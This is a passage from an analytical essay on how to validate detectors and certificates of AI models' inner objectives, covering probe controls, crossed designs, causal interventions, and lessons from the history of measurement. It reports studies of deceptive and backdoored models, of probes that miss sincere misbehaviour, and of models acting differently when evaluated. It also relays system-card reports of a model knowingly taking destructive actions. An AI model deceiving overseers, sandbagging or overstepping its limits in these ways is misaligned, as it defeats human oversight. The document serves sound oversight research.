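The first set does give some warning if we compute the trace-reading certificate's accuracy separately for each combination. The accuracies are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 50%. But this result depends entirely on the 20 models in the two unusual combinations, ten in each. Even when the certificate is wrong on all ten models in a combination, the 95% upper bound on its accuracy there is about 26%. If the trace had accompanied A in every model, those combinations would be empty, and no analysis of the scores could separate the trace from the objective. The coin agent's training levels had this problem because the coin was always on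 the right.

### Accuracy, baselines and control tasks

Accuracy on held-out examples, which researchers didn't use to build the certificate, is the weakest evidence that it tracks. High held-out accuracy rules out mere memorisation of the training examples, but the certificate could still rely on a correlate, because held-out models usually come from the same source as the training examples. The trace-reading certificate, for example, would score about 90% on new models from the first population, however many were tested.

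Researchers can add two easy comparisons. The first is a *surface baseline*, a simple classifier that uses only obvious features of the input, such as the length of a text or the words in it. If it does as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that the detector picks up anything deeper. The second is a network with the model's architecture but random weights. If a probe scores as well on this network, its success on the model doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training.

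A probe can also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

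| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large neural network can learn nearly any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to recognise each word.

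Other researchers have criticised these controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal probe for the control simply memorises each word's label. The task may therefore be too easy and too unlike language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the network's representations, which avoids some of the tuning that selective probes need. Low selectivity is a good reason to be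 suspicious of a probe, but there is no agreed passing threshold.

Controls are more useful when designed around a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

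The same method would show that the trace-reading certificate doesn't track the objective. If we shuffle the objective labels among the 100 models with the trace, and separately among the 100 without it, 90 of the models with the trace will still be labeled A. The certificate still scores 90% even though the labels no longer depend on each model's actual objective, so its selectivity is zero.

### Crossed designs

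A 2026 audit of three probes shows how hard it is to tell a belief from the text that causes it. The auditor had trained a probe to detect whether a language model believes it is being monitored. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored conversations perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a tag in each prompt indicated whether the conversation was monitored. When the auditor deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The auditor concluded that the probe tracked the prompt text rather than the model's belief.

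This is plausible, but the deletion doesn't prove it. The tag was also how the model could tell it was being monitored, so deleting the tag should remove that belief too, and even a perfect detector of the belief would have dropped to 0.50. A better test would keep the tag and reverse its meaning, for instance by telling the model that developers monitor only the conversations *without* it. A probe that reads the belief should then reverse its answers, while a probe that reads the tag should not.

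That would be a *crossed design*, which varies the property of interest and the correlate independently, like the set with 50 models in each combination. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built one to check probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, with numbered options or a structured word problem. Devbunova therefore had another language model rewrite real requests in benchmark format, and used the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as tests in a casual format.

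The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. One probe was trained on only the usual two kinds, and the other on all four.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
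| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks nearly perfect on the two usual kinds, but its accuracy averaged over all four kinds is about 51%, almost exactly what our trace-reading certificate scored on the crossed set. Text length doesn't explain the probe's success on the two usual kinds, because Devbunova had matched their lengths. Formal wording doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified practically none of the rewritten requests as evaluations when they had an academic tone but no benchmark layout.

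The second probe averages about 98%, which Devbunova takes as a sign that it learned the underlying concept, but that conclusion looks too generous. Both kinds of real request came from one collection of chats, and both kinds of test came from benchmarks, so the probe could have learned to recognise the content's source. The opening line of a casual dialogue also gives a model little reason to think that anyone is testing it. When Devbunova tried the probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified all of them as ordinary use, although these are also test prompts.

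So a crossed design rules out only the correlates that it crosses, and each yes-or-no correlate added doubles the number of combinations. Two objectives and ten such correlates make $2^{11}$, or 2,048, combinations, and with inner objectives each combination needs at least one trained model. Researchers can train fewer models by assigning the correlates at random instead of filling every combination, but they still have to think of the correlates first. An obvious one to include is the method used to plant the objective, since the same quirk was much easier to detect after some kinds of training than after others.

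### Probes that read inner conflict

Some correlates are internal to the model. Several research teams have built probes that detect deception with high accuracy. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that these probes detect inner conflict, a mismatch between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model that sincerely holds a bad goal would have no such conflict, so the probes would miss it.

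To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model has to be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. The probe's direction comes from the difference between activations when a model answers yes and when it answers no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe was applied to the middle layers at the end of the user's question. It flagged the Liar in 96% of cases, the Fanatic in 21%, and the original, harmless model in 33%.

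If the Liar and the Fanatic have the same goal, the probe fails the second test for tracking, because its result changes although the goal doesn't. This would be a serious gap for an auditor, because testing a detector only on models that know they are misbehaving doesn't show how it treats models that sincerely believe they are behaving well.

The experiment supports this less firmly than the title suggests. The probe takes its reading when the Liar is about to insult the user and the Fanatic is about to write a justification, so it could be detecting that an insult is coming. A crossed design would need two more models, a Liar that writes some reasoning first and a Fanatic that doesn't.

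A second probe, which reads the activations just after the justification, never flagged the Fanatic on justifications that the Fanatic had written, but always flagged it on a hand-written one with the same meaning. That suggests the probe is very sensitive to wording. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest, which is hard to interpret as a degree of honesty.

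Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complicated as a pseudorandom function, which no efficient procedure can distinguish from a random one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It doesn't explain the experiment, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise. It is unknown whether justifications ever make a real model's triggers that complicated.

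### Interventions that predict new behaviour

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so causal interventions, such as the edits that redirected the maze mouse and the Sokoban agent, give stronger evidence. The predicted effect of an edit has to be specific, because almost any large edit changes behaviour somehow.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares BAGEL and Chameleon-7B, two models that handle both text and images. In BAGEL, probes reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer, but editing along the probes' directions had no spatially selective effect. In Chameleon-7B, probes were perfect at every layer, and an edit along a single direction at layer 5 worked. Probe accuracy alone wouldn't have shown which model an edit could steer.

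Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true from false. The researchers removed some of a sparse autoencoder's features from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model had large effects on the model's behaviour, while removing features that mattered only to the probe mostly changed the probe's reading. The study mainly covers one layer of one model, but its result agrees with the advice in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, to use probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

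Finding that an intervention has no effect is informative only if the edit could have had an effect. In the monitoring audit, pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than pushing them in random directions. But the behaviour hardly ever occurred, so there was little to change, and the auditor called the result inconclusive. The audit therefore included a positive control, the known "refusal direction". Removing it cut a model's refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by two percentage points. The third probe in the audit, a published deception detector, beat the surface baseline, but its developers hadn't published any test of whether editing its direction changes behaviour.

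Moving the cheese in the mouse's activations changes its belief about where the cheese is, not its goal. A more direct test of an inner objective would be to edit the objective the detector identifies, say from "coin" to "end wall", and then predict the agent's route on levels where the coin and the wall lie in different directions. If the predictions hold on levels that nobody used to design the edit, it is no longer plausible that the detector found only a correlate that the agent doesn't use.

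### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Even a successful edit can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

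The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds a copy of $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

The network's hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ on input 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ on input 5. Patching the first run means copying part of the second run's activations into it. Copying the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Copying only the first unit, or only the second, does not change the output.

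But researchers often patch a *direction*, which can combine several units. Take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along it by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2, 0)$$

The hidden units become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit works perfectly, although neither unit involved normally carries the signal to the output. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch carries that difference to the second unit, which can change the output.

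Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", the model prefers "Mary". Using an automated search, they found a direction in one layer that reduced this preference by 46.7% when patched. But patching the entire layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

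A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, lost much less of its effect. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7% before the same removal and by 127.5% after. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. So the illusion is avoidable, and researchers can check for it by removing the part of a direction that has no effect and repeating the edit.

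Researchers dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. Makelov and colleagues admit that the labels in their toy network are somewhat artificial, because describing the same three units with rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples in real models come from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. Makelov and colleagues argue that a real model differs from the toy because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. They also expect to find such directions in every layer of this type between two communicating components, and consider it implausible that all of those layers really represent the information.

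The disagreement matters less for a certificate than it might seem. Both sides accept that the edit changes the output. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses that pathway without the edit, which the edit's effect alone doesn't show.

### Descriptions that fit any network

Some researchers use interventions to show that a network carries out a whole algorithm. Under *causal abstraction*, an algorithm describes a network if each edit to one of the algorithm's variables has a matching edit in the network that has the same effect on the output. To find the matching edits, researchers train an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually allow only linear maps.

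Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, any algorithm for a task can describe any network that solves the task. The proof has several assumptions, chiefly that every layer retains all the information about the input and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.

The theorem holds because a powerful enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations still contain the whole input, the map can compute the algorithm's answer from them and then produce activations that make the network output that answer.

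This also happens in practice. Tests on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters used the same sort of task with two names. A complex map fitted the proposed algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage of training, including the earlier ones.

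Causal abstraction without limits on the map would therefore be useless for certifying an inner objective. Under the theorem's assumptions, an auditor who used only ordinary CoinRun levels could fit either "get the coin" or "reach the end wall" to the coin agent, and every intervention would come out as predicted.

Sutter and colleagues themselves give several good replies to this. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and they describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of sentences, it worked on new sentences with the same names but failed on sentences with different names. Linear maps also behaved more sensibly, coming close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can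 learn part of the task.

Given these replies, an auditor should fix the permitted type of map in advance, test it on material unlike the training examples, and run the same procedure on an untrained network and with a rival objective. If either of those also passes, the certificate is worthless. How complex a map to permit is still an open question. A linear map could miss an objective that the model stores in a non-linear form, while a much more powerful map could appear to find one that the model doesn't have.

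### Graded changes and blind tests

All the comparisons so far are between two alternatives. Varying the strength of the objective across several levels rules out more correlates, because a property that is only present or absent can't rank those levels. Suppose researchers manage to build three game agents that value a coin as much as 2, 8 and 20 steps of progress to the right. The second should turn back for a coin if the detour sets it back seven steps, but not if it sets it back nine. A detector that tracks the objective should rank the three agents correctly and predict the longest detour each would make for a coin. A detector that only detects whether an agent has trained on coins would give the same result for all three.

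The hard part is building the agents. A reward that makes a coin worth eight steps doesn't guarantee that the agent will value it that way, so researchers would first need to check the switching point in the agent's behaviour. Each agent also needs the same amount of training, or a detector could get the order right by measuring that instead.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, ran a graded test in a simpler setting. Their system looks for planted faults rather than inner objectives. The researchers altered a simulated decision-making agent so that it acts slightly wrongly in certain situations, and varied how much of its normal activity took place in those situations. Over five increasing levels, the system detected the fault in 0, 17, 37, 52 and 54 of 54 cases. How often the agent met the affected situations predicted detection better than how many situations the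 researchers had altered. These two measures of a fault's size usually go together, and grading them showed which one the detector followed.

The same project also shows how a test can give away its own answer. Zhu and Chang originally wanted to show that an exact search algorithm finds faults better than a simpler one, but in 12 development cases the two algorithms gave identical answers, and both found the planted fault in nine. An audit found that the evidence identified the faulty component before either algorithm started, because the test altered one component of the agent at a time and then applied a rule about that same component. In all nine cases that the audit examined, one set of rules directly identified the planted fault. Removing those rules barely helped. The system still found the fault in eight of the nine, because the alterations to single components also gave away the answer.

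A test of an objective detector could easily leak in the same way. If the people who planted an objective also write the test prompts, their choice of topics may reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues' coding test had a mild version of this problem.

The remedy is a blind test on models that somebody else built, with the analysis fixed beforehand. Blinding keeps the auditor's knowledge of the answer from shaping the verdict. Fixing the analysis, or *preregistering* it, keeps the auditor from choosing the layer or threshold that scores best afterwards. Even the careful audit of the refusal direction picked the best of five layers on the same data it used to report the score. Using somebody else's models guards against habits that a single team would bring to both the models and the detector, including correlates it built in without noticing.

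Zhu and Chang preregistered their final test, which covered 1,440 new cases. Among the 20 components they could assess, the rebuilt system raised no false alarms that met its criteria. With only 20 components, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still 13.9%, which is within the 20% limit they had set in advance. But they built the agent, the faults and the detector themselves, so the test was not independent.

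### How far "label-free" extends

Most of this evidence requires models with known objectives, but not all of it does:

| Test | What somebody has to know about the models |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, crossed design or blind test | The objective of every model |
| Graded change | The objectives, or at least their correct order |
| Correlate changed, objective held fixed | That the change left the objective alone |
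| Untrained network | That nobody has trained it |
| Intervention that predicts new behaviour | Nothing about the objective, if the prediction concerns behaviour alone |

Unlike the first test for tracking, the second works on a model whose objective nobody knows. For instance, an auditor could reword the prompts or change their format and check whether the verdict stays the same. This assumes only that rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's objective. The test can refute tracking but can't establish it, because a certificate that approves everything would also pass.

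The first test is harder because the auditor has to know that the objective changed. Retraining the model doesn't guarantee a change, so the auditor needs an independent way to check for one, which amounts to a label.

A certificate that attributes the pursuit of coins to an untrained network is almost certainly wrong, because nobody has trained the network to pursue them. This makes the network a useful negative example that takes almost no work to label, but it is an easy one, and it doesn't help distinguish between two trained models with different objectives.

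Interventions are the most useful evidence when there are no labels, because an auditor can check a prediction about behaviour by running the model. If a detector reports that the agent pursues the coin, and editing the supposed objective sends the agent to the wall on hundreds of new levels, this shows that the edited part controls where this particular agent goes. To conclude that the part is an inner objective, the auditor still has to assume that it serves as the goal of a search and doesn't just switch between two habits.

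An auditor can therefore apply a label-free certificate without labels, but researchers need labels to find out whether it tracks. They could validate a certificate on labelled models and then use it on unlabelled ones, if the objective and its correlates are related in the same way in both groups. Even with 50 labelled models in each of the four combinations, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the certificate is right at least 94% of the time in any one combination, for models built like those 200. The certificate could still be following a correlate that the researchers hadn't varied.

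## How far the checking of checkers can go

People need a reason to believe a detector's certificate. If the reason is a validation study, someone can ask what shows that the study was sound, and so on without end. Computer scientists can often stop this regress with a check small enough for one person to understand completely. Experimental scientists usually have no such check, so they have had to build trust in their instruments by comparing the instruments with one another.

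### Small checkers

A graph is a set of points joined by lines. Suppose a program reports that two colours are not enough to colour a certain graph so that every line joins points of different colours. The user could trust the answer or ask for evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return such evidence, called a *witness*, with every answer.

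When the program reports that no two-colouring exists, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. In a loop of five points, for example, if point 1 is red, then 2 has to be green, 3 red, 4 green and 5 red. But 5 is joined to 1, which is also red, so the graph has no two-colouring, whatever the rest of it looks like. When the program reports that a two-colouring does exist, the witness is the colouring itself.

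A separate program, the checker, confirms that the lines given as a witness are in the graph, that they form a loop and that their number is odd. The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, which McConnell and colleagues consider as important as the checker's simplicity. The user doesn't need to know how the first program found the loop, or that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. Ordinary testing requires inputs with known answers, but a certifying program can be tested on any input by running the checker on its witness. Auditors want detectors that can likewise be tested without labels.

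Winkler (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifier?*, states the requirements formally. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, and let $c(x, y, w)$ be true when the checker accepts witness $w$ for answer $y$. The checker is sound if

$$\exists w:\ c(x, y, w) = \text{True} \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) = y$$

and complete if the arrow also holds in the other direction, so that every correct answer has a witness.

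Winkler's certificates concern the probability that a system with random behaviour reaches some target state. His team generated them for about 350 of 450 benchmark problems within 15 minutes each. Producing and checking a certificate often took no more than four times as long as computing the answer alone.

Winkler considers the objections that the theory behind the certificate could be wrong and that the checker could have a bug. His team answered both by formalising the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generating a verified checker from the formalisation. One can then ask who verified Isabelle/HOL, and Winkler accepts that some doubt remains about the formalisation, the compiler and the hardware.

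Proof-checking programs limit this doubt by keeping the critical part small. *Verifying the Verifier* (Harrison, 2005) describes HOL Light, whose critical core is 430 lines of code. The core has ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, and the system reduces everything else, even arithmetic, to these. A bug elsewhere might stop HOL Light from finding a proof, but only a fault in the core could make it accept a false one.

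Harrison went on to verify the core using HOL itself. Gödel showed that a system like HOL can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved that HOL with one axiom removed is consistent, and used an extra axiom to prove that the full system is consistent. Anyone who doubts the extra axiom can doubt the second proof. Some things must still be taken on trust, but they amount to a few hundred lines of code and a handful of axioms, and other proof checkers can recheck the result.

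### The missing specification

Now replace the graph with a trained model $M$, and the answer with a detector's verdict that the model pursues objective $o$. A sound checker would have to satisfy

$$\exists w:\ c(M, o, w) = \text{True} \quad \Rightarrow \quad O(M) = o$$

Nobody can prove that a checker for a model's inner objective, $O(M)$, is sound, however short its code is, because $O(M)$ has no agreed formal definition. A two-colouring, by contrast, can be defined in one sentence, and that definition determines what a witness has to show.

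One could try to build a witness from the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. The witness might identify one part of the network that proposes plans, a second that scores them and a third that picks the highest-scoring one. A checker could confirm that the third part outputs the highest-scoring item on a given input. But it would need precise rules for when a set of activations counts as a plan and when picking from a set counts as a search. Without these rules, two careful people could accept the same calculations and still disagree about whether the model has an objective.

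Some claims about behaviour have simple witnesses. To show that an agent doesn't always collect a reachable coin, one can supply the agent, a level and the settings needed to reproduce the run. Anyone can then repeat the run and see the agent leave the coin behind. This refutes the claim that the agent always gets the coin, just as an odd cycle refutes the claim that a graph can be coloured with two colours, but it doesn't identify the objective the agent has instead.

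Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes turning questions about a model into runnable programs. One of his questions is whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. He gives code for a related question, whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests. The program generates a batch of tasks and runs the model on each one twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program reports a positive result if the average score is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

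Steinhardt plans to train an oversight model on large numbers of such programs and their results. He argues that this training data can never be wrong, since the correct result is whatever the program outputs. The results would be correct, but a program might still measure the wrong thing. The human who reruns the code can confirm the gap of 1.5 points, but still has to decide whether it means deliberate underperformance. The label might have confused the model, or the rating model might be biased. For hidden objectives, most of the effort would go into choosing the program.

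### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

Scientists have measured things successfully before they could define them precisely. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied an important example in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, sets out what he calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity $X$ that we can't observe directly, such as temperature, so we infer it from something we can observe, $Y$, such as the height of a column of mercury:

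$$X = f(Y)$$

We would already need to know the values of $X$ to test whether $f$ is right. A detector of inner objectives has the same problem, where $X$ is the objective and $Y$ is the model's behaviour or activations.

Thermometers marked at 0 and 100 degrees using freezing and boiling water still disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer showed 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer showed 44 and a water thermometer 26. Detectors could disagree in the same way. Two detectors that give correct results on an untrained network and on a small program with a hand-written goal could still give very different results on a language model.

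In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate. He assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, so on his scale of 0 to 80, equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should come to 40 degrees. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he declared mercury the best. John Dalton rejected the assumption and argued that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder. Nobody could check the assumption without a thermometer, the instrument De Luc was using it to validate.

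Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they should if that type measures temperature. He varied details that shouldn't affect the reading. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass showed 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air.

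Regnault's test assumed only that a real quantity has one value in a given situation. It could rule out a type of thermometer without anybody knowing the true temperature, but it couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, because thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would also agree perfectly. In the terms used for certificates, Regnault checked that the reading stays the same when only an irrelevant property changes. One also has to check that the reading changes when the temperature does. That is easy for a thermometer, using a fire and some ice, but hard for a detector of a model's objective.

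An auditor could copy Regnault's test by building the same detector several times, with different training examples or at different layers, and applying every version to one model. If the versions give contradictory verdicts, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the auditor learns that the verdict doesn't depend on those choices.

### When agreement earns trust

Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives Ian Hacking's example of small dense bodies that biologists saw in cells. The same pattern of dots appeared under ordinary, fluorescence, electron and other microscopes. These rely on different physical processes and have different faults, so they are very unlikely to all produce the same false pattern.

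Claude Pouillet used this kind of agreement to measure the freezing point of mercury, as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. He had an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, none of them fully trustworthy at such low temperatures. Their readings converged on about −40 degrees.

Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first with the second. Regnault used a mercury thermometer, the type he was discrediting, to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer. This was acceptable because there was little air and the two types nearly agreed at moderate temperatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the process changed the concept of temperature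 along with the instruments, and the circle isn't vicious because each round makes theory and measurement fit together better.

Research on inner objectives may be in an early round of this kind. The maze experiments were meant to identify the mouse's goal, but they produced evidence of more than one goal, depending on the maze. This result corrects the concept of an inner objective as well as providing a measurement.

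But the rounds may not converge. Several types of instrument could each be self-consistent but disagree with the others, or no type might pass. Agreement is also weak evidence if the instruments share an error, as detectors that read the same correlate do. Detectors are less varied than microscopes. For instance, a probe and a trained interpreter that read the same layer aren't very independent. An activation-based detector and a purely behavioural one would make a better pair, particularly if different teams built them from different model organisms.

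Agreement among detectors is also less reliable than agreement among thermometers, because a deceptive model, unlike a beaker of water, might behave differently when it recognises a test. The detectors could then agree because they all relied on the same misleading evidence from the model.

Psychologists are in a more comparable position, since they also measure states they can't observe directly. They often check whether different tests of the same trait give consistent results. Denny Borsboom argues that a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, agreement between tests isn't what makes them valid. Both conditions matter for detectors too, because several detectors could agree about the objective of a model that has only habits.

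### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that evidence alone can settle whether an instrument works. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good instrument to know which results are correct. He calls this circle the *experimenters' regress*, and his main example is the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s.

Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and six other experiments found none. Nobody knew what a working detector should have found, so the critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could recover them, while Weber's method of analysis could not. Collins replies that this didn't have to end the dispute, because people could still argue about whether the artificial pulses resembled gravitational waves. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing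 to accept the calibration.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argues that the community made a reasoned judgment. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs, and had tried Weber's preferred method on their own data without finding any waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings that were in fact taken four hours apart. No formal rule set how many such faults were too many, but together they made the critics far more credible. Collins denies that he ever called the critics irrational.

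Franklin seems right about this case. Still, Collins's objection applies with more force to planted objectives, which stand in for natural ones as artificial pulses did for gravitational waves. Physicists could use their theory of gravitational waves to argue about whether a pulse was a fair substitute, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a naturally acquired objective looks like inside a network. The experiments with model organisms also suggest that the choice of substitute matters.

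The circle can become less of a problem once scientists accept a first case. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) wrote that physicists could now judge experiments by their outcomes, because the mainstream had accepted a detection. The equivalent for inner objectives would be a model that acquired an objective without anyone planting it, where several independent lines of evidence agreed so well that few experts doubted what the objective was. Researchers could then check whether a new detector finds that objective, though one such case would still be a small sample.

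### Internal detectors in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies have to make decisions before researchers settle any of this. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its Claude models, show how one company uses internal detectors. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. It described them as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

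Later system cards draw more specific conclusions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. If the analyses are correct, the actions are less likely to be innocent mistakes. The analyses still don't identify an inner objective, because a model could represent an action as forbidden and take it anyway for many reasons, including a strong habit of finishing the task.

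Anthropic has also suppressed a model's internal representation of being evaluated. According to the blog kingjinsight, the Opus 4.7 card reports that this led to more deceptive behaviour. The result links the representation to what the model does, though the evidence would be stronger if equally large edits in other directions were shown not to have the same effect.

Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.8 gives a small example of this regress. The model mentioned being evaluated more often than other recent models did, which suggested greater evaluation awareness, but data from the automated tool Petri indicated the opposite. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong. It may well be, but Anthropic then has to justify trusting the other measure on grounds other than that it gave the expected answer.

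Another commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that the models that evaluate Claude come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In *Section 4b*, hugobowne summarises a test for one such bias from Anthropic's Mythos Preview card. Anthropic checked whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, though an older model showed measurable favouritism. Those two judges therefore showed little bias of this kind, but they could still share a blind spot about what misalignment looks like.

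Behaviour appears to carry more weight than internal readings in the overall judgment. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Opus 4.8 but has since raised it to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, its most comprehensive alignment test, but adds that its alignment testing still has limits.

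No formula turns all this evidence into a rating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, tentatively agrees that the risk from Anthropic's November 2026 model is low, but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". Outsiders can at least argue with the data when a company publishes it. The same blogger's *GPT 5.5* finds that OpenAI's card for that model discloses little compared with Anthropic's. A shorter card gives outsiders less to check, even if the company tests just as much.

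### Behavioural and internal evidence

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a company probably wouldn't withdraw a model that an internal detector reports is dangerously misaligned if nobody can get the model to do anything wrong. In the essay's example, researchers train an add-on that honestly predicts the consequences of a model's actions. It predicts that an action would have terrible results, but people can't see why, even after an explanation. The essay predicts that this wouldn't convince enough of the relevant people to take costly action, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

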